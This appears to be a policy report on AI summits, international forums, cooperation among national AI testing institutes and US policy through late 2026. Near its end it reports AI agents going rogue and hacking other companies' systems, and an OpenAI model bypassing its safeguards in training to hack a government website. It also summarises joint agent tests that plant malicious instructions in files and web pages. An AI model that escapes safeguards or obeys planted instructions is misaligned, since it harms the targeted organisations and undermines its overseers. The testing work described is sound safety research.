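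The rival explanation is that Britain was following Washington. Tasioulas and colleagues thought the refusal reflected strategic alignment with the United States and an existing preference for lighter rules than the EU's. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* notes that many people saw a reversal of Labour's earlier plan to regulate AI. The timing fits, since Trump had just decided on tariffs that would hit Britain, and the government had chosen not to retaliate immediately. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it would keep open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

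Downing Street denied this and said the decision was based on Britain's national interest. Some of the evidence supports the denial. Britain signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, even though the environment was reportedly among the American objections. Twycross's letter also promised legislation on AI, which was unlikely to please the Trump administration. According to the Law Gazette, the two governments refused for "contrary reasons", since Britain wanted a firmer text.

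Downing Street's account was less consistent than that reading suggests. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that officials also said the statement did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security". Wanting more on security means wanting a stronger text, but a complaint about opportunity usually means the text is too restrictive. Opportunity was also the theme of Vance's speech that day.

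New Delhi is a better test of the official explanation. The declaration there said less about danger than the Paris statement. It recognized that security, voluntary industry-led measures and technical solutions were important, but it named no threat to national security. If saying too little about national security had been enough to make Britain refuse in Paris, Britain should have refused in New Delhi as well. Instead, both Britain and the United States endorsed the text. Britain may have had other reasons to sign, such as its trade relations with India, and two summits are a small sample, but the official reasons cannot fully account for the pattern.

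National security and alignment with Washington may be connected motives. Britain's institute tests unreleased American models with the companies' consent, and the government regards that testing as security work. A British minister who wanted to protect this access had a reason to avoid a public split with Washington over a statement that offered nothing in return. No official has given this explanation, but it would account for Britain's refusal, its endorsement a year later and its denial in between. The access proved unreliable in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from everyone outside the United States.

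### What governments get from attending

For hosts, the most visible gain is investment. The British summit admitted about 100 people from 30 countries, according to CSIS, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. The larger guest list made agreement harder but suited President Emmanuel Macron's aim of attracting money, and France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. Macron advertised French nuclear power as a source of electricity for data centers. He still supported regulation, telling the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward," but according to DW, he also called for less red tape. The €109 billion was far more specific than anything the summit's statement contained on safety.

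India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-hosted that summit and called there for "governance and standards" to manage risks, The Wire reported. When India held its own summit a year later, it focused more on access. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said all the participants had accepted the aim of making AI resources available to everyone in society, The Week (2026) reported. A senior official in his ministry said the event was deliberately opened to the public to democratize it, and 300,000 people came.

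The Indian government also wanted a long list of signatures. Vaishnaw said on February 20 that more than 70 governments and organizations had signed and that he hoped to pass 80, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. He then delayed the statement's release by a day to collect more. A host that measures success by the number of signatures has little reason to insist on a demanding text, because each firm promise is likely to reduce that number.

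The summit also brought India closer to Washington. In News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026), the foreign ministry linked the agreements to supply chains, critical minerals and "trusted compute", meaning secure access to the computers that run AI. India has many engineers but imports its most advanced chips, so this access may be worth more to it than anything in its own declaration.

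Switzerland has less to gain from investment announcements and has budgeted much less for its summit. Its advantage is Geneva, which already hosts much of the UN's work. Hosting lets a small country influence the agenda for a year and meet with governments and companies it could not easily meet otherwise. The Swiss minister in charge favors light regulation, so the official theme of linking innovation with trust suits both his view and the country's usual role as a neutral host.

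Kenya has no frontier developer and has not hosted a summit, but its record suggests that it values having a voice. It has endorsed the most widely supported text at all four summits, and it is the only African member of the network of institutes. Few other forums would put Kenyan officials in the same small group as the people who test frontier models in London and Washington. Through these contacts, Kenya can learn about dangers in systems that its citizens use but that it had no part in building. Attending could also bring money, since Kenya is among the countries that might apply for the American financing on offer in New Delhi.

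A summit also gives ministers from such countries access to AI companies. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both appeared on stage in New Delhi. Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a partnership with the Indian conglomerate Tata that week, and that Nvidia was working with local providers to expand India's AI infrastructure. A government without this kind of market cannot count on the companies making time for it.

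China's motives are easier to see in what it opposes. Asked in November 2026 about an American-led declaration on supply chains, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI should benefit all humanity and opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed groupings (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). This matches China's record at the summits, where it endorsed the broad texts at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but was not part of the smaller Seoul agreement on safety science.

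Her principle also serves China's interests. A broad forum gives China legitimacy and an audience of developing countries, while the smaller groups exclude it or aim to limit its access to technology. China has some interest in the technical work. CSIS reported that China announced its own body around the time of the Paris summit in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, though this body works differently from the British and American ones.

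### Have the summits become trade fairs?

Many people who welcomed the Bletchley summit think the later ones lost their purpose. Before the Paris statement came out, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign it because it was too vague. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". Axios described the New Delhi meeting as a place where governments made deals with AI companies, most of them American. Brookings called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", although its researchers found that safety and testing still came up in many discussions.

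Defenders of the broader agenda correctly say that it brought in more governments. Many countries have little to say about the risk of losing control of a frontier model, but care about the cost of computing, support for their languages and the loss of jobs. A summit that ignored those subjects would probably have remained a meeting of about thirty countries. A second defence is that governments could build binding laws on the commitments later. For that reason Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, thought the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential".

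The other reply is that the original agenda was wrong. Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the move away from safety "rhetoric" about existential threats and toward sustainability, human rights and the future of work. Attendance figures can't settle this disagreement about which harms matter most. The argument fits the Paris summit better than the one in New Delhi, where the declaration dropped the language on catastrophe and most of the language on harm.

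The argument based on the number of signatories is weaker than it may seem, because the countries that joined later were not the ones that build frontier models. The United States and China had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. More signatures on a text that leaves out testing do not make frontier models safer, though additional governments matter for other purposes, such as reporting incidents, protecting their own users and giving any future rules legitimacy.

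A summit with many participants can also produce an agreement among only some of them. In Seoul, a smaller group of governments adopted a technical statement on safety science alongside the ministers' broader one. France and India could have done the same, so although a large guest list explains why the main text became weaker, it doesn't explain why nobody wrote a stricter one for the governments that wanted it.

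In New Delhi, the nearest substitute was a set of voluntary promises by companies, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. After the Paris summit, there was little reason to expect such promises to get much publicity. CSIS found that many companies had met the Seoul commitment to publish safety frameworks, but none presented its framework in Paris, where they preferred to launch products. Safety researchers met at side events, and CSIS described their discussion as lively but far from the center of the summit.

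The Geneva summit could show whether the series can recover. The Swiss government supports minimum standards on extreme risks and could put them into a narrower text, which about ten governments with institutes could sign without waiting for eighty others.

### Choosing among forums

Governments that dislike the summits can work through other forums. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits and would rather concentrate on existing commitments, including the UN's.

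| Forum | Who takes part | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | A voice for every country, with advice from a scientific panel of 40 | Slow to agree, and the United States opposes it |
| World AI cooperation organization, proposed by China | Open to countries that want to join | A possible route to Chinese technology and training | Close association with one great power |
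| G7 and OECD | Mostly rich democracies | Detailed work on company reporting and shared definitions | China and India are not members |
| Pax Silica | Partners of the United States | Chips, investment and supply chain security | Pressure to align with American policy, with little focus on model safety |

The UN Dialogue grew out of the 2024 Global Digital Compact and first met in Geneva in July 2026. It suits governments that cannot get into the smaller groups, because any UN member can speak there, whereas the British government chose whom to invite to Bletchley. Governments that want technical results soon will get less from it. With almost every country included, it is hard to agree on anything precise, and sharing dangerous test results would be unwise.

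In Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organization. Such a body would appeal to a country that wants affordable AI and finds the American offer too expensive or too political. Chinese developers already publish many of the strongest open models, which governments can use without joining. Membership would have to provide something more, such as money, training or computers, to be worth the risk of displeasing Washington.

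The G7 and OECD have the most developed arrangement for getting information from companies. G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers in 2023, and the OECD runs a reporting framework in which companies describe how they follow it. Brookings reported in 2026 that a second version was underway. A rich country with its own AI companies gains from working through the G7 and OECD, because its firms would rather answer one questionnaire than several. But the companies write the answers themselves, so a government that wants to check them still needs testers.

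Pax Silica is the most useful for governments worried about supplies. Its founding members signed a first declaration in December 2025. On November 15, 2026, the United States signed another, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories will protect sensitive technology from theft and smuggling, and they plan five working groups. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the declaration, lists one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and another on the security and resilience of AI. More countries are interested in the wider American effort, and Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) counted 35 in June.

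The group also complicates the American case against global governance. Its members affirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies on sensitive technology, which is a form of international governance, and intend to discuss how to regulate AI. The Trump administration seems to object mainly to forums that include countries it distrusts or that might restrict American companies. This is a normal position for a country with the leading AI companies, but it is narrower than the one Kratsios stated in New Delhi.

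For the United States and China, a direct channel may be worth more than any of these forums. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two governments would use their talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other about AI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, VOA reported. In September, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious incidents, but it was not yet operating by mid-November. If it works, it will connect the two governments whose companies build most of the frontier models, without giving other governments a say.

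Most governments can join several forums at once. India, for example, endorsed the Paris statement, hosted the next summit and joined Pax Silica while keeping its seat at the UN. The main burden is staffing, which is harder for small foreign ministries than for large ones. Joining several forums will also become harder if Washington or Beijing starts asking partners to choose, as Mao's objection to exclusive groupings suggests could happen.

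A government that mainly wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs a technical institute with partners abroad, because none of the forums in the table tests models. Six of the ten governments that signed in San Francisco, including the United States and Britain, also belong to the network of institutes, so joining the American supply chain group has not stopped them from working together on testing.

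## Cooperation between the institutes

Institute staff compare test results, share code and translate each other's test questions. This technical work has some protection from politics because few ministers follow it closely. IAPS argued in 2024 that model tests had also made cooperation agreements easier to reach by giving decision-makers a shared language. Since then, trouble between the governments that fund the technical work has tested whether it can survive.

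### The network from 2024 to 2026

The Seoul Statement of Intent of May 2024 placed few demands on its signatories but encouraged their institutes to share findings across borders. The signatories lacked a common vocabulary. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, noted in its analysis of the statement that there was no consensus on how a "frontier" model differs from an "advanced" one, or on what counts as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

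The United States chaired the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when it launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion, which meant sharing tools with countries at every level of development. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) reported over $11 million in research funding commitments. The American contribution included $3.8 million through USAID, the US aid agency. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, so that money may never have reached the agency's partners.

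The network's members met in Vancouver in July 2025. The head of the South Korean institute said they had agreed to keep working together even though their governments' approaches were diverging, according to Yoo (2025) in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. They also discussed dropping "safety" from the network's name, as Britain and the United States had done with their own institutes, but some members, whom Yoo did not name, objected and the proposal failed.

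The objections did not last. In San Diego in December, the members adopted the network's present name, without "safety", and made the UK its coordinator. The change followed calls led by the UK, according to *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025). Six of the ten members (Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea) still have "safety" in the names of their own institutes.

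The US center and the UK government describe the network's purpose differently. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the center takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The UK government cited public trust, which it called vital to the adoption of AI. Both purposes are partly economic, but only the American one includes opposing an adversary. A member that buys technology from both the United States and China could accept the British purpose more easily.

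The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, and planned to work next on testing AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks.

### How a joint test works

The network's first joint test was a pilot in October and November 2024. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains how the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran it. They chose Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta that each could run without asking for access. They agreed on three public tests: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), reading questions that sometimes have no answer (SQuAD2.0), and a knowledge test in fourteen languages (MMMLU).

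The institutes wanted to find out whether three laboratories would get the same result from the same model, so it did not matter much that the benchmarks GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were already too easy to distinguish the best models. Each team recorded its settings, and the experts met weekly to compare them.

| Institute | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, after debugging | Reading score | Instructions for the reading test |
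|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic, with no examples |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, but Singapore's score was 6.5 points lower. The teams exchanged code, read the model's output together, and traced the gap to two choices. One was the limit on how much the model could write, which can cut it off before it reaches an answer. The other was parsing, in which a program extracts the answer from the text and can mark a correct solution as wrong if it looks in the wrong place.

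After the fix, the results from Singapore and the United States almost matched. The UK's result remained 1.6 points below that of the United States, perhaps because the UK used different worked examples.

The reading scores differed for another reason, which debugging could not remove. The American team had spent extra time writing instructions that suited the test, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's. Both scores are valid. The British score is closer to what a user gets from a plain request, while the American score is closer to what the model can do with carefully written instructions. The American approach is safer for testing dangerous abilities, because an attacker will also put effort into the instructions.

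The pilot also showed that institutes can test different versions of a model under the same name. For example, hosts sometimes compress a model to save memory, and the compressed copy may perform differently from the original. A published score therefore means little unless the institute also states which copy it tested and with what settings.

### Languages and agents

In the pilot, the US institute ran the fourteen-language test alone and gave the model, Llama, worked examples only in English. Llama did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. The members concluded that native speakers should help, and Singapore organized the next exercise around them. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), that exercise tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, and the institutes supplied the linguists.

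The most ambitious exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of private information, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent would read contained a malicious instruction. All the tools were simulated, so no agent could send real money or messages.

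Singapore ran the main tests. Staff at each institute then judged what the agents had done, without seeing the verdicts of two other AI models that were also judging them. Of the two agents, one passed about 46 percent of the tasks and the other about 23 percent.

These pass rates are a poor measure of safety. An agent failed an innocent task if it refused the task or could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the innocent tasks. A more capable agent could therefore score higher without being more careful.

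The AI judges disagreed with the humans in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One judge model supports only English, according to its developer, which probably partly explains the weaker results in those languages. The disagreement matters because institutes increasingly rely on AI judges to grade thousands of answers.

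The UK led a separate strand of tests on hacking, which the EU AI Office and Australia also ran. They changed one setting at a time on two open models. Choosing a harder set of tasks affected the success rate far more than any change of prompt or tools. One model hit its token limit in about 81 percent of its failed attempts on the harder set, but doubling the limit barely helped. Running ten attempts at each task made the results only slightly more certain than running five. Other institutes can save money by using these findings when they design their own tests.

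The institutes did not share the work evenly. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what every member did in the three exercises and found that the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Canada is rich, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The records do not show whether either country wanted a bigger role.

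Joint testing may also have slowed. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025. The network has since focused on writing down what its members learned.

### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

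- decide what a test is for before running it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its typical performance, and set up the test to match
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short
- report each evaluation separately
- write main findings that non-specialists can understand
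- give estimates of uncertainty and make tests resemble real use
- consider other languages and cultures

Several of these points come directly from the joint tests. The third would have explained the gap in the pilot's reading scores. The points don't specify which models an institute should test or what result should worry a government, which is probably why ten governments with different policies could agree on them.

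The same document listed five open questions. By July, members had published papers on three of them.

| Open question | Answer since then |
|---|---|
| Should a test start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm? | None |
| What should evaluators do first when resources are limited? | France: start with the decision the test will inform, and run cheap tests before expensive ones |
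| What should evaluators publish? | Canada: nearly everything, except details that would help attackers or spoil the tests |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None |
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems, and not just models? | Singapore: build realistic settings, and combine fixed rules, AI judges and people |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July. Drawing on a lesson from the pilot, it recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but allows them to prompt each model differently to find out the most it can do. It also recommends checking automatic graders against human judgments on a sample.

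The network's guidance covers only existing tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out red-teaming, agents, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, and the interpretation of results. These are most of the subjects that matter for dangerous capabilities. The omissions are reasonable because the network wrote the guidance for private evaluators who are just starting out, but its members have not yet publicly agreed on how to handle these subjects, which are the hardest part of their own work.

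### Britain and the United States

Cooperation is closest between pairs of institutes. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to develop safety tests together, according to Jackson. That November their institutes published their first joint results on a model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported. In December they published joint results on OpenAI's o1.

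The institutes' joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 consisted of what NIST called "separate but complementary tests", run during a limited period of early access. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the model's release. An advantage of separate tests is that two teams using different methods are less likely to miss the same problem.

The partnership continued through the change of US president in 2025, the renaming of both institutes, and the halt to the US center's publications in June 2026. In July 2026 the two institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together. In September the White House reportedly asked for new models to be withheld from British testers pending an American review. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, based on a Politico report, attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official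 said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

That seems to conflict with the British record. The UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to a letter from its director quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, launched on September 1, was the first Anthropic model that the institute had not tested before release. The American review of GPT-6 Astra may have finished in time, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

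That week, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York to propose a single set of global principles for AI, and President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request to withhold models may have been unrelated to that dispute, since the stated reason was to secure American systems first.

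The Telegraph reported on October 11 that Washington had reversed its decision, according to Rozen in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Good relations between the two institutes did not protect Britain's access, and regaining it took the involvement of ministers and the King.

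The access is valuable. On December 1, the UK institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had each solved its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network that took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The institute ran the test with the models' usual safeguards off, which requires the developer's help when the model is closed.

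### Other agreements and shared research money

Other pairs of governments have begun to make agreements. The Canadian and South Korean institutes signed a memorandum on AI safety in July 2026, according to Khan (2026) in *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*. In November, Britain and Norway, which is not in the network, said they would strengthen cooperation between the UK institute and AI Norway. The ministers committed only to "explore" sharing testing methods and knowledge of advanced systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

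Funding is a firmer sign of cooperation. The UK institute's Alignment Project, a £27 million fund for outside research on making AI systems do what people intend, awarded its first 60 grants, across eight countries, in February 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the Australian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian research organization CIFAR among the project's partners, but does not give the amount either contributed. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

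The list includes several American companies and foundations but no American government body. The project would therefore lose nothing directly if the US government stopped cooperating on AI safety, though it would be affected more if the companies lost interest.

### India and China

Both India and China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and both have since set up bodies of their own, but neither belongs to the network.

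India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025, two months after the network's launch. The institute is a hub for universities and other research centers, which take on projects such as detecting deepfakes and reducing bias. This structure suits a government more interested in using AI widely than in testing frontier models, but it leaves India without a central laboratory to take part in joint exercises. India was also not among the ten countries that adopted the Seoul Statement of Intent, from which the network grew. Its absence from the network is therefore more likely due to timing and priorities than to distrust. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group, in 2026, so a general reluctance to join such groups can't explain its absence.

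The members are worse off without India. They tested agents in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institution, and those were two of the three languages in which AI judges did worst. India could correct the judges' mistakes in these languages more easily than any current member. For now, its testing links with Britain are mostly commercial. Under a scheme announced on December 3, a British company will work with the Indian firm CRED to try out ways of stress-testing AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms*.

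The China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in February 2025, is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It gives foreign institutes a point of contact, but it can't speak for every part of the Chinese government that deals with AI.

China looks very unlikely to join while the US center wants the network to counter authoritarian influence. The members can also study Chinese models without China's help, because companies such as Z.ai publish their weights. China has no such access to the closed American models, so it would probably gain more from joining than the members would from admitting it. Without China, though, the members miss the chance to learn how Chinese developers test their models before release, and they lack a working channel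 if one of those models causes an incident abroad.

Some proposals would involve countries outside the network. Finlay (2026), who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, suggested in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that the institutes link their work to the UN's scientific panel on AI. That would give non-members some influence over what testers measure, but it would also tie the institutes to a process the United States opposes. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico report, Burnham wants a global "pact" on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027 and would need both American and Chinese agreement.

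### Could the network manage without the United States?

The network would not necessarily collapse without the United States, even though the country has most of the leading developers, hosted two of the network's main meetings and supplied its first chair.

| What the network needs | What an American exit would take away | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Models to test | Possibly American goodwill over early access to closed models | Open models, and Britain's voluntary agreements with developers |
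| Methods and software | New work from the US center, and its staff's advice | Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot testing tools, and American work already published |
| Money for research | Little at present | The Alignment Project and members' own budgets |
| Influence on companies | The member whose guidelines American companies are most likely to follow | Guidance from nine members, including the EU, which has a law to enforce |

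The best evidence that the network could continue without the United States is the agent exercise, the largest of the three, which nine other members completed without American participation. The exercise's hacking strand did run on software that the US center had published, and the 2026 guidance also builds on a draft from NIST. Members could keep using both after an American exit, but would have to update them on their own.

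Early access to unreleased models matters less to the network than to Britain. None of the three joint exercises appears to have used such a model. The institutes that test them do so through their own agreements with developers, which the White House can interrupt whether or not the United States is a member of the network. Without such agreements, the UK institute could still test open models, which trail closed ones by only a few months in hacking ability.

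A British withdrawal would probably do more damage to the network's daily work than an American one. Britain coordinates the network, led the hacking tests, and built one of the two main software tools. Singapore, which ran most of the other tests, would be nearly as hard to replace. The United States could still do serious harm by making Britain choose between its partners in the network and its access to American models. British ministers worked hard to recover that access in October, and they might well give up some of the network's work to keep it.

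## What a change of government or priorities does to the institutes

Every institute in the network depends on a government whose priorities can change. Since the first AI summit, the United States, Britain, South Korea and Canada have all changed leaders, and the American and British governments have each also changed their AI policies without an election. No member has closed an institute, but politicians have changed what some institutes do, whom they answer to and how much the public hears from them.

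### Six routes

| Route | Example | Speed | How easily a later government can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking an order | Trump's cancellation of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Hours | Easily on paper, by signing a new order |
| Appointments | Collin Burns's removal from the US center, April 2026 | Days | Slowly, because finding a successor takes months |
| Renaming | "AI" to "SI" in US agencies, September 2026 | Days | Easily, at the cost of some confusion |
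| New reporting line | The UK institute's move to the Cabinet Office, July 2026 | Days on paper, months in practice | With difficulty if the old department no longer exists |
| Budget | Britain's flat spending plan of October 2025 | Six months or more | At the next budget, though lost staff return slowly |
| Rival body | The testing scheme led by the security agencies, June 2026 | One to two months | With difficulty once the rival has staff, secret tests and contacts with developers |

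The fastest changes have had little effect on testing. Trump's renaming order came out on September 29, 2026, and NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new title by the next day, but the center's task list stayed almost the same. Removing a director is also quick but does more harm, because the post can stay empty for a long time.

A government can sideline an institute by giving the important decisions to a rival agency. This is the hardest method for outsiders to notice, because the institute keeps its name, staff and tasks, and ministers can keep praising it.

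### The American center in Trump's first year

Biden's 2023 order required frontier developers to share safety test results with the federal government. Trump rescinded it within hours of taking office and called the requirement one of his predecessor's most "radical practices", according to *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), a commentary from a free-market think tank in Florida. The Center for American Progress counts only two main categories of rules for AI and cloud companies in the order, and considers both small compared with what Trump's administration has since assembled.

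The revocation did little direct damage to the center, because a commerce secretary had set it up, Congress was paying for it, and its access to models came from agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that stayed in force. But the government lost its legal means of compelling developers that refused to cooperate.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, kept the center and assigned it tasks. A year later the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, checked the plan's 103 recommendations against the public record in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). It found that agencies had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and were still working on nine. It could not verify the other 33.

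The audit described model evaluation as further along than the plan's proposals on access to computing. CAISI had kept testing models throughout the first year. In November 2025 it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released that month. But the Wilson Center found nothing in the public record on whether agencies use such results when they buy software or protect critical infrastructure.

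### Mythos and the June order

The administration's approach changed in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could hack. In March, Anthropic's leaders told the White House that the model was an "unstoppable weapon", according to people involved whom the Wilson Center cites. The company released it to about 50 organizations in April. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) says that this release and a hacking model from OpenAI reshaped the administration's AI policy. The government had a good reason to want its own testers, because the main warning about Mythos came from the company that planned to sell it.

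On May 5 the center announced its new agreements with developers. The consulting firm EY noted that some companies had therefore promised early access a month before any order called for it.

The White House was ready to sign a version of the order in late May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony, but it cancelled after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers" wanted, and Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on the American lead over China. Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2. Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, and the final order allowed up to 30.

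The White House gave the Treasury and the security agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches, and 60 days to design the tests and the voluntary framework. They roughly met the second deadline, as an official said in early August that the framework was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The text stayed secret, and on September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

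By then the government had shown that it would intervene even without a published framework. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's models on June 12. According to press reports that the Center for American Progress cites, two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration approved.

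Commentators disagree about how much changed. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" in which a White House opposed to regulation shaped the industry company by company. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argued that there was no shift, because the administration had always preferred broad executive discretion to ordinary rulemaking. The second reading explains more of what happened to the center. The administration became more worried about AI, but a few officials still made decisions case by case, and an agency has no guaranteed part in decisions made that way.

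### Escaped models and the September accord

The June order dealt mainly with people using AI to break into computers. Over the summer and autumn, concern also grew about models doing so without instructions. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* says OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

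Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of new models, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. Trump, who had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", blamed the alarm on "negative forces". But on September 29 he announced an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Independent auditors would assess whether the companies' systems work as their designers intended, and the companies promised to keep their tools from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways". Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reported in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor the results.

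Five days after the accord, Trump formed the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the other three leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the War Department and the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The Force is also supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, although the center was already supposed to be their main contact on testing. The White House has separately asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risks.

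The Force is a committee with no laboratory, so it can't replace the center's testers. It could become the main user of their work or leave them out, and public information doesn't show which it will do.

On December 3 the Force met the six companies and agreed on dates for the accord, which previously had none. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

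| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

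The commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract. The wording on the board meeting is even weaker. Companies "will aim" to hold one, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

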